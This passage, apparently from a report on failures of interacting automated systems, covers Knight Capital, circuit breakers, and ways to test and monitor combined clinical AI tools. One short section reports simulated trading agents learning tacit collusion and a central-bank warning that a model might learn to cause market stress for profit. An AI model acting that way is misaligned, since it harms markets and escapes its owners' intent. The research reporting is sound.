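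The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains why this missed step became so costly. The eighth server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the code that counted completed purchases and signaled the function to stop, but did not retest what remained. The new code reused the setting that had once switched on the old function. When customers' orders arrived with that setting, seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth kept sending orders without registering that it had finished.

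In the 45 minutes the program ran, 212 customer orders led to more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion it had not meant to sell. It lost over $460 million.

Knight had several chances to stop the unexpected trades. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old function, but the emails were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account that collected the trades had a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could block an order. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. Those servers then ran the old function too, and the losses grew faster.

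Two versions of one program can interact as badly as two different tools. A second technician could have compared the servers in minutes. Software could also have compared the number of orders entering the program with the number leaving it, since 212 orders should never produce millions. Staff needed permission to disconnect the program before they found the cause.

### The controls that followed

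The programs in all these cases mostly followed fixed rules and did not learn from experience, so regulators introduced controls that limit what a program can do, regardless of why it does it.

| Control | What it does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limits | Block orders that exceed a set price, size or total exposure | Acceptable orders from many firms that add up |
| Price bands | Prevent trades too far from a security's recent average price | Effects on other securities whose prices depend on it |
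| Market-wide circuit breaker | Pauses all US shares after a large fall in the S&P 500 | A fall that the index does not yet show |
| Shutdown function | Cancels all of a firm's waiting orders | Trades that have already happened |
| Testing rules | Require firms to test a trading program before use | Reactions to other firms' programs |

Pre-trade limits became compulsory for US brokers in 2011, so Knight was already subject to them. Its compliance staff had listed the firm's controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, but had not asked what would happen if the order program itself malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case the SEC (2013) brought under the rule.

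The first price controls for individual stocks arrived within weeks of the Flash Crash. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes a five-minute trading halt after a stock's price moved 10% in five minutes. Such a halt begins only after the bad trades have happened. From 2013, exchanges replaced it with price bands, which prevent those trades. Regulators also tightened the market-wide circuit breaker that year. A fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 now triggers a 15-minute halt, except late in the day, and a fall of 20% closes the market until the next morning.

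European Union rules that took effect in 2018 are stricter about testing. A firm must test a trading algorithm before using it and after any substantial update, in an environment separate from the live market. It must check that the algorithm works with the exchange's systems and does not contribute to disorderly trading, then introduce it with preset limits on the value and number of orders. The firm must be able to cancel all its unfilled orders at once, and its monitoring must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. Every year it must test its systems at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months.

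These rules would have addressed most of what went wrong at Knight. They would do less to prevent another Flash Crash because a firm cannot test its algorithm against its competitors' programs, which are secret. It can replay old market data, but recorded prices do not respond to the new algorithm's orders. Running bordeebook's program against profnath's past prices, for example, would not reproduce the loop. A simulated competitor that responds would reveal the loop if the firm guessed the competitor's rule correctly.

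### Do pauses calm a market or hasten selling?

A pause in trading gives people time to check whether a price makes sense and allows buyers to return. But traders who expect a pause may sell early to avoid being stuck with shares they can't sell. Economists call this a magnet effect, because the limit that triggers the pause seems to pull the price towards it.

On 4 January 2016, China introduced a stock market circuit breaker that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market hit both limits that day. On 7 January it fell 5% in under half an hour, and when trading resumed after the pause, the fall reached 7% within about two minutes. The regulator suspended the circuit breaker that evening. Prices might have fallen steeply anyway, but the design gave investors a strong reason to sell quickly, because after the first pause a further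 drop of two percentage points would stop them trading until the next day.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) show mathematically in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* that a circuit breaker can make a market more likely to reach the limit that triggers it, even when every investor behaves rationally. In their model, the breaker lowers prices and makes them more volatile, and the effect gets stronger as the price approaches the limit.

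Evidence from the United States is more favourable but still mixed. In *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (2019), Hautsch and Horvath compared pauses in individual stocks on Nasdaq with similar price movements that did not trigger one. Pauses tended to interrupt a price trend and helped the market find a new price, but volatility and trading costs rose afterwards. The market-wide breaker stopped trading on four days in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic began. An industry working group later concluded that those halts had calmed the market, and found no clear sign that investors had rushed to sell before them. But the group included the exchanges that operate the breaker, and nobody can know what would have happened on those days without the halts.

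A short pause probably helps most when prices have moved because buyers are temporarily missing, as in 2010. It can do much less when investors have new reasons to sell. The gap between limits also matters. In the US, after a 7% fall halts trading, a further fall of six percentage points triggers the next halt, which lasts only 15 minutes.

### Trading programs that learn

Learning programs raise a different problem, since nobody writes down the rules they will follow. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated a market in which several trading programs had useful information about an asset and learned by trial and error which trades earned the most. The programs made higher profits than competition should have allowed, although they could not communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate.

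The researchers found two ways the programs learned to trade cautiously. In some markets, the others retaliated when a price movement suggested that one had traded aggressively. In others, bad luck after an aggressive trade taught the programs to avoid such trades altogether, and they all acquired the same bias because they learned in the same way. Neither a price band nor a circuit breaker would detect either pattern, since prices never move violently. A supervisor would have to examine profits or test the programs against a competitor that learns differently.

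Language models appear less prone than people to herding, which means ignoring what they know and copying the trades before theirs. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a classic herding experiment with language models and report that the models relied on their own information more than people did. The models could still be led to herd when they were told to maximise profit and herding was the profitable choice. In a real market, however, many models would read the same news and could all reach the same conclusion without copying anyone.

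In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) let language models trade with one another in a simulated stock market. The models consistently followed the strategies in their instructions, and the market produced both sensible prices and bubbles. Lopez-Lira warns that similar models given similar instructions could respond the same way at the same time.

The arithmetic of that risk is simple. Suppose 100 programs each buy or sell one contract, and *ρ* is the correlation between their choices. Then:

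typical gap between buying and selling = √(100 × (1 + 99 × ρ))

If the programs choose independently, the typical gap is 10 contracts. At a correlation of 0.4, it is about 64, so other traders would need to absorb more than six times as much. That correlation is close to the average that Kohli measured between language models' errors, but trading decisions could be more or less correlated than errors on a language test. Kirilenko and colleagues' results suggest that the traders who usually absorb the gap have little room to take more.

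In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using AI could take increasingly similar positions and act alike in a crisis, and that a flaw in a widely used model could lead many firms to misjudge the same risk. It also said that a trading model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. The experiments described here took place in simulated markets, so they don't show how often such behaviour occurs in real ones.

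### Limits, stops and restarts in any workflow

The same choices arise wherever programs respond to one another. Suppose a hospital ward's program, to be safe, orders 10% more of a drug each day than the pharmacy's program forecasts, and the pharmacy's program forecasts 5% more than the ward's last order. Each order is then 1.10 × 1.05, or 1.155, times the previous one, so orders double in about five days.

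The hospital should base its order limit on a figure from outside the loop, such as the number of beds multiplied by the largest normal daily dose. A cap of 150% of last week's orders would only slow the growth, because the cap would rise with the orders. The Flash Crash seller's 9% rule had the same weakness, since it was tied to trading volume, which the seller's own sales helped to raise. The hospital should also limit total outstanding orders as well as each order, as with the cap on a customer's credits.

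Someone then needs the authority to stop the programs without first explaining what went wrong. How fast the programs may act depends on how quickly that person can respond:

largest safe rate = greatest acceptable harm / time needed to notice and stop

If the pharmacy can afford to waste $6,000 of stock and nobody checks orders for 12 hours overnight, the programs should be able to spend no more than $500 an hour. If a rate high enough to be useful would cause too much harm before anyone could react, the stop has to be automatic. This applies to share trading and to many chains of software. In chains of software, Paul and Nandy's circuit breakers limited how far faults spread.

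Stopping a program leaves work unfinished. Some of the ward's orders may be on a delivery van and others still waiting for approval. The hospital should decide in advance which to cancel, which to complete and which to give to a person. It also needs a way to keep ordering while the program is stopped, such as having a pharmacist order last month's average amount. A market can close for 15 minutes with little lasting damage, but a program that controls a patient's infusion cannot simply stop. Its safe state may be to continue at the last dose a clinician approved and call a nurse.

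A timer alone should not restart the programs. Staff should first know why the programs stopped and check that each one is using current data. Programs that supply others should restart before those that depend on them, a sequence the markets failed to follow in August 2015. Limits on orders should start low, and staff should return to an older version of the software only after checking that it still works with everything around it.

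The pharmacy should also recalculate its forecast from the patients now on the ward, because the inflated orders would otherwise become the starting point for the next round. A sensible starting point is not enough if the factors stay the same. When profnath's price dropped to $106.23, bordeebook's program again multiplied it by 1.27059. If profnath had switched its old rule back on, the book's price would have started to climb again the next day.

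## Testing and monitoring the combination

The booksellers' pricing loop would have appeared within a few rounds of any test that ran both programs together. A hospital can test its tools together in five ways, from cheapest to most expensive: replay old cases, run the tools silently on live data, plant faults, rehearse with staff, or run a live trial. It should start with the cheap tests, because a few days of replay can expose a problem that would otherwise spoil a year-long trial.

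### Tests that leave patients' care unchanged

In a joint replay, the hospital runs the same past cases through every tool and compares the outputs. This shows how many alerts each person would have received, how often two tools would have contradicted each other, and which cases every tool would have missed. Each tool must receive only the data that was available at the time. If a noon score uses a creatinine result that came back at 2 p.m., the replay will make the tool look better than it is.

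The number of cases limits how rare a problem the replay can find. If a conflict affects 1% of patients, the chance that 300 cases include none is:

0.99^300 ≈ 5%

A replay cannot show what staff would have done with the alerts or how patients would have responded, because the treatment in the old records stays the same. It may also have to leave out the scribe if the hospital has no recordings of past consultations.

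In silent running, a tool processes live data but staff do not see its output. This reveals late results, empty data fields and bursts of alerts that may not appear in a tidy set of old records. Only the new tool has to be silent. If the sepsis predictor is already in use, the kidney predictor can run in the background while the hospital counts how often its alerts coincide with sepsis alerts. Because nobody acts on a silent alert, this test cannot reveal alert fatigue or a runaway loop.

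The hospital also has to decide how early a warning must come to be useful. *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients* (Holdsworth, Kling and colleagues, 2021) describes a US teaching hospital that checked a vendor's deterioration model on 6,232 hospital stays before launching it. The vendor's test had not required a minimum warning time. The hospital's clinicians wanted at least six hours, so they counted only emergencies that occurred 6 to 18 hours after a prediction. At the threshold they chose, the model caught 20% of these emergencies, and 20% of its alerts were correct. A test of combined tools should also take timing into account, so that a kidney alert does not count as a success if it arrives after the first dose of a harmful antibiotic.

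Testers inject faults by planting errors in a copy of the system and checking which tools or people detect them. Paul and Nandy did this with software failures, and Liu and colleagues with false diagnoses. In the emergency department, testers could delete a creatinine result, make it six hours old or change its units. A creatinine of 1.2 milligrams per decilitre is about 106 micromoles per litre, so a tool that confused the units would treat the patient's kidney function as extremely abnormal. The sepsis predictor reads the same field, so both tools might send a false alert.

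If none of *n* planted faults gets through, the true share that would is probably below 3/*n*, or 5% for 60 faults. The estimate applies only to faults like the ones planted, so testers should draw them from incident reports as well as their own imagination. Fault injection does not measure how often such faults occur in real work.

Rehearsals are the cheapest way to find out what people do when tools conflict. Clinicians treat simulated patients using the real screens and alerts, while observers record which treatment they choose and how long they take. The same doctor can treat different cases with neither tool, with each tool alone, and with both, so differences between doctors affect the comparison much less. But doctors may be unusually careful when they know they are being watched, and a morning rehearsal won't reproduce the conditions at the end of a night shift.

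### The two-by-two trial

Only a live trial can show whether patients do better. In a two-by-two trial, researchers randomly assign patients to four groups, which receive neither tool, one tool, the other tool, or both. Suppose a trial of the sepsis and kidney predictors gives these rates of adverse events (harm during care):

| | Without kidney predictor | With kidney predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Without sepsis predictor | 10% | 8% |
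| With sepsis predictor | 8% | 9% |

Each tool alone prevents two adverse events per 100 patients, but together they prevent only one. If their benefits had simply added up, the rate with both would have been 6%. The interaction is the difference between that figure and the actual 9%:

interaction = (both − first alone) − (second alone − neither)

interaction = (9 − 8) − (8 − 10) = +3 percentage points

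A positive interaction is bad here because the outcome is harmful. A hospital that compared only "both" with "neither" would see the outcome's rate fall from 10% to 9% and keep both tools, although it would do better to switch one off.

Researchers often use this design for a different purpose, to test two treatments in one trial by comparing everyone who received each treatment with everyone who did not. In this example, the average rate is 8.5% with the sepsis predictor and 9% without it, an apparent benefit of half a percentage point. That average is misleading because the predictor prevents two events per 100 patients by itself but adds one when the kidney predictor is already running. Kahan, Juszczak and colleagues (2025), in *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials*, warn that this comparison assumes no interaction. They say one trial generally cannot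 serve both purposes well, and that many trials meant to study an interaction enrol too few patients to detect it.

The reason is mathematical. Suppose a trial divides *N* patients equally among the four groups, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. A tool's average effect compares one half of the patients with the other half. The interaction combines four separate quarters, and each adds its own chance variation:

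standard error of average effect = √(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

standard error of interaction = √(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

An interaction's standard error is twice as large as a main effect's. Halving a standard error takes four times as many patients, so a trial needs about four times the sample to detect an interaction as large as a main effect. Brookes, Whitely and colleagues (2004), in *Subgroup analyses in randomized trials*, found the same in simulations, where a trial with an 80% chance of detecting an overall effect had only a 29% chance of detecting an interaction of that size.

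Smaller interactions need even larger samples. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) bases its figure on an interaction half as large as the main effect, which multiplies the required sample by four again. An interaction twice as large as the overall effect needs no extra patients, but *Subgroup analyses in randomised controlled trials* describes smaller ones as much more likely.

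With the invented rates, a trial would need about 11,100 patients for an 80% chance of detecting the three-point interaction. An ordinary two-group trial would need about 2,700 patients to detect a fall from 10% to 7%.

### Trials that came close

At least one trial has tested two AI tools this way. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of an artificial intelligence-based quality improvement system*, randomly assigned 1,076 patients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, at a hospital in Wuhan. One tool drew a box around possible polyps, and the other displayed a speed gauge that warned doctors when they were withdrawing the camera too fast. The researchers suspected that two displays might overload the doctor. They measured how often doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer.

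| Group | Patients | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Neither tool | 271 | 14.76% |
| Polyp detector | 268 | 21.27% |
| Speed gauge | 269 | 24.54% |
| Both | 268 | 30.60% |

interaction = (30.60 − 21.27) − (24.54 − 14.76) ≈ −0.45 percentage points

The benefits added up almost exactly, but the 95% confidence interval for the interaction runs from about −10 to +10 points, so the tools could still strongly interfere with or reinforce each other. A trial of these tools would need roughly 24,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point interaction.

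In pairwise comparisons, Yao and colleagues found a statistically significant gain from adding the gauge to the detector, but not from adding the detector to the gauge. They suggested that slower withdrawal had already given doctors time to spot polyps, leaving less for the detector to do. The rates give little support to this, because the detector raised detection by nearly as much with the gauge (6.1 points) as without it (6.5 points), even though only the gain without the gauge was statistically significant.

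The answer also depends on the scale. The detector alone multiplied the detection rate by 1.44 and the gauge alone by 1.66. If these effects had multiplied, both tools together would have reached a rate of 35.4%, so the combination fell short on that scale. Researchers should choose a scale before they see the results. Percentage points are usually more useful to a hospital because they convert directly into numbers of patients.

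An interaction may also change with the time of day. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of the Role of Artificial Intelligence*, combined these data with data from an earlier trial. Without AI, doctors found adenomas in 13.7% of examinations early in a half-day session and 5.7% late in one. With both tools, they found adenomas in 27.8% early and 35.4% late. Patients were not randomly assigned to time slots, but the drop without AI is large enough that a hospital should include late shifts in its rehearsals and trials.

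Four-group trials are rare even in this well-studied field. Cold, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-aided quality assurance versus standard colonoscopy*, found six randomised trials of tools that monitor how well doctors examine the bowel, only one of which, by Yao and colleagues, used four groups. Two of the others tested a product that also detected polyps, so they could not separate the effects of the two functions.

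*Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer* (Takvorian, Gabriel and colleagues, 2024) mainly tested an interaction, although it was between prompts to people and not between AI tools. A machine-learning model identified 4,450 cancer patients with at least a 10% risk of dying within 180 days, and every clinician received text reminders to discuss those patients' wishes. Some clinicians also received weekly comparisons with their colleagues, and some patients received a short questionnaire. Clinicians recorded a conversation with 11.2% of patients with neither addition, 11.5% with either one alone and 14.1% with both. The interaction was only just statistically significant. If it is real, two separate trials, one of each addition, would probably have led the hospital to drop both.

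A similar trial of prompts to prescribe statins had a different result. According to *Learnings from Implementation Strategies to Improve Lipid Management*, prompts to clinicians worked whether or not patients were also prompted, while prompts to patients alone had no effect. Either pattern would have been hard to predict.

Hospitals can now build such trials into their record systems. *Development to implementation to evaluation* (Morrison, Overley and colleagues, 2026) describes how six hospitals used standard features of Epic's software to find eligible sepsis patients, randomise them and show an alert based on a machine-learning model. In *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, the system logged kidney-injury alerts for the comparison group but did not show them, so researchers could identify comparable patients in both groups.

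Takvorian and colleagues randomised whole clinical teams for the clinician prompt. This limits how much doctors apply what they learn from the prompt to patients in other groups, but it usually requires more patients, so most hospitals would have to join a shared trial. Until one exists, the realistic alternative is to use rehearsals and more frequent outcomes, such as the time to a suitable antibiotic.

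### Ten tools, six runs

Ten tools make 45 pairs and can be switched on and off in 2^10 = 1,024 combinations. Baidu's self-driving system Apollo, which Kästner and colleagues use as an example, had 18 learned models, which make 153 pairs and 262,144 combinations. Nobody can run a trial with a separate group for each of those combinations. Kahan and colleagues point out that even six treatments would need 64 groups.

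The link map rules out pairs of tools that cannot affect each other. Pairwise test design reduces the work further by covering many pairs in each run. The tester chooses a small set of combinations that together put every pair of tools in all four states: neither on, only the first on, only the second on, and both on. For ten tools, six runs are enough.

| Run | Tools switched on |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
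| 2 | A, B, C, D, E, F |
| 3 | A, B, C, G, H, I |
| 4 | A, D, E, G, H, J |
| 5 | B, D, F, G, I, J |
| 6 | C, E, F, H, I, J |

Each tool is on in three of runs 2 to 6, and no two tools are on in the same three. Any two sets of three runs out of five must overlap, so every pair of tools is on together at least once. Because the sets differ, each tool in a pair is also on at least once without the other. Run 1 covers the case where both are off.

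This works well for failures that appear whenever two tools are on, such as a lost alert or a duplicate order, if the test cases trigger them. It can miss a failure that needs three tools, since A, F and J are never all on. It also doesn't measure small changes in the rate of harm, because that would take thousands of patients in each run. In a replay, a tool that doesn't use the other tools' output will behave the same whether they are on or off, so the runs are useful for such tools mainly in rehearsals, where people respond.

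The four-tool emergency department needs even less testing. The hospital can test all tools off, all tools on, and each tool off in turn with the other three on. These six runs, out of a possible 16, cover every on/off setting of each pair of tools and include the combination the hospital plans to use.

### What each tool assumes and promises

An interface guarantee is a written statement of the conditions a tool's inputs must meet and the properties its outputs will have. The table gives invented examples.

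| Tool | Assumes | Promises |
|---|---|---|
| AI scribe | A clear recording in a supported language | A list of every medicine the patient mentions, or a list marked "incomplete" |
| Kidney-injury predictor | A complete medicine list, and creatinine in known units from the past 24 hours | A score within five minutes of a new result, or "no score" if data are missing or old |
| Alert display | A patient identifier and time on every alert | Delivery to the named doctor within one minute |

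The hospital then checks that each assumption matches a guarantee. Here, the kidney predictor assumes a complete list but the scribe may send an incomplete one, so somebody has to decide what the predictor should do in that case. This check finds the problem without running either tool. Guarantees also reduce retesting, because when the scribe changes, the hospital can first check whether it still meets its own guarantees. Ten tools then need ten sets of these tests, one per tool, instead of 45, one per pair.

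Some engineers would say that good component tests and complete guarantees are sufficient. This argument is strong for ordinary software. If every part of a tax program gives the correct output for every input it accepts, and its guarantees meet the next part's requirements, the whole program must be correct. Guarantees might also have prevented some of the worst failures described earlier. Requiring all eight servers to run the same version would have stopped Knight Capital's faulty release, and a similar rule would have caught the search system that converted documents and questions with different models.

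The argument fails for learned models because their specifications can usually guarantee only average performance. Suppose a scribe is specified to record 95% of the medicines that patients mention, and it misses 50 out of 1,000. If 100 of the 1,000 are over-the-counter painkillers and all 50 omissions are among them, the scribe meets its specification but misses half of the drugs that matter most to the kidney predictor. A more accurate upstream model can also make the final result worse, as the captioning and distance experiments showed. No interface document covers the conflict between the sepsis and kidney predictors over fluid, because the two exchange nothing.

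Guarantees therefore work well for controlling units, timing, versions and missing data, but they can't replace joint tests of accuracy or treatment. As a useful addition, Kästner and colleagues suggest giving each component some test cases that it must pass whatever else is installed. A hospital could keep 60 clear-cut sepsis cases and check that an alert reaches the right doctor in every combination of tools it allows.

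### Monitoring after launch

Tests before launch cover the versions and patients that existed at the time. After launch, the hospital needs a routine that treats the tools as one system:

1. Give each patient visit one identifier that every tool records. Without it, nobody can tell that a sepsis alert and a kidney alert concerned the same decision.
2. Store each tool's inputs as it received them, along with its output, version, settings and the time. A later correction to the patient's record must not overwrite the stored copy.
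3. Measure joint outcomes, such as total alerts per doctor, the time to a suitable antibiotic, and kidney injuries among patients with both alerts.
4. Retest linked tools after any update.
5. Practise switching off each tool while the others keep running.

Version records need particular care. *Baseline AI Economic Literacy and Enacted Adoption of Artificial Intelligence Tools* followed staff at two Romanian cancer centres that used three AI tools. The study's records include an update to one of them, a documentation assistant, from version 5.1 to 5.2 partway through. Without that entry, an analyst might have thought the doctors were responsible for a sudden change in the notes.

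Holdsworth and colleagues planned to track outcomes for each hospital unit, including deaths, emergency calls and transfers to intensive care, as well as who responded to an alert and how long the response took. Both outcome and response measures are necessary because serious harm is too rare to give a quick warning. Suppose 50 patients a month trigger both the sepsis and kidney alerts, and 20% of them normally develop a kidney injury. Chance alone could produce a monthly rate from about 9% to 31%. A rise in the time doctors take to resolve conflicting alerts would probably show up sooner. A fall in one tool's measured accuracy needs separate investigation, since it may mean the tool is working.

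After an update, the hospital should run the old and new versions on the same stored cases and compare the outputs. If 40 of 1,000 change, a clinician can review only those 40. The hospital should then rerun every tool that reads the updated tool's output, and repeat the rehearsal for any tool that affects the same decision. It should also run a fixed set of cases every week, because a change in the outputs may reveal an update the vendor did not announce. For language models, it should allow for normal variation between runs.

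Switching off one tool can disrupt another. For example, if the kidney alert displays whether a sepsis alert is active, it must show "unknown" when the sepsis predictor is off, because "no sepsis alert" may falsely reassure a doctor. The hospital should practise each shutdown in a test environment and then on a quiet shift, timing it and checking that staff know what to do without the tool.

### Replaying an incident with one tool removed

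Suppose the woman in the emergency department received an antibiotic that harmed her kidneys, and no kidney alert appeared before the doctor ordered it. An investigator can replay her case from the stored inputs, first with all four tools and then with each tool removed in turn.

| Tools running | Kidney alert before the order? |
|---|---|
| All four | No |
| Without the sepsis predictor | Yes |
| Without the bleed detector | No |
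| Without the scribe | No |

The first run shows whether the replay reproduces what happened. If it doesn't, some input or setting is missing, and the other runs prove little. Here, removing the sepsis predictor brings the kidney alert back. The investigator finds that the hospital had given all its tools a shared silent period, so the sepsis alert suppressed the kidney alert. Both predictors had worked correctly. The remedy is to give them separate silent periods and keep the sepsis predictor.

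If removing either one of two tools stops a harmful output, the output depended on both. If the output stops only when both are removed, each tool was enough to cause it alone. Replacing outputs stage by stage is better for finding a wrong answer in a chain, while removing whole tools can explain harm that occurred even though every answer was right.

A replay with a tool removed is reliable only up to the point where the tool's absence would have changed what someone did. Without a sepsis alert, the doctor might not have ordered the antibiotic, and the patient's later blood results would then have been different. To go past that point, the investigator can show the reconstructed screens to several clinicians who don't know the case and ask what they would order.

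### Release criteria for the emergency department

These thresholds are invented. A real hospital should set its own, and agree on them before anyone sees the test results.

| Requirement | Test | Threshold for release |
|---|---|---|
| Manageable workload | Four weeks of silent running | No more than 6 alerts per doctor per shift on average, and no more than 3 in any hour |
| Useful alerts | The same four weeks | At least 25% of all alerts correct |
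| Visible conflicts | Replay of at least 300 past cases | Every sepsis–kidney conflict reaches one named doctor as a single message |
| Reliable delivery | 60 clear-cut sepsis cases in all six combinations of tools | All 60 alerts reach the right doctor within 5 minutes each time |
| Resistance to faults | 60 planted errors in creatinine results and medicine lists | None leads to a treatment order before a tool or person notices |
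| Safe decisions | 20 doctors each treat 6 simulated patients, with some sessions at night | At least 108 of 120 decisions safe for both the infection and the kidneys |
| No harmful delay | The same rehearsal | Median time to an antibiotic no more than 5 minutes longer than with the sepsis predictor alone |
| Complete records | 100 randomly chosen cases | Staff can replay at least 99 from stored inputs and versions |
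| Independent shutdown | Switch off each tool in turn | Off within 5 minutes, with no unplanned change in the other three |
| Control of updates | Practice update of each tool | All linked tools retested, and the old version restored within 30 minutes |
| Someone in charge | Five unannounced calls, two of them at night | The owner of the sepsis–kidney pair or a deputy answers within 15 minutes every time |

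The hospital should also set a threshold for pausing the combination after launch, such as an average of more than nine alerts per doctor per shift for two weeks. If the tools fail a criterion only when the sepsis and kidney predictors run together, the hospital can launch one and keep the other silent until it fixes the problem.
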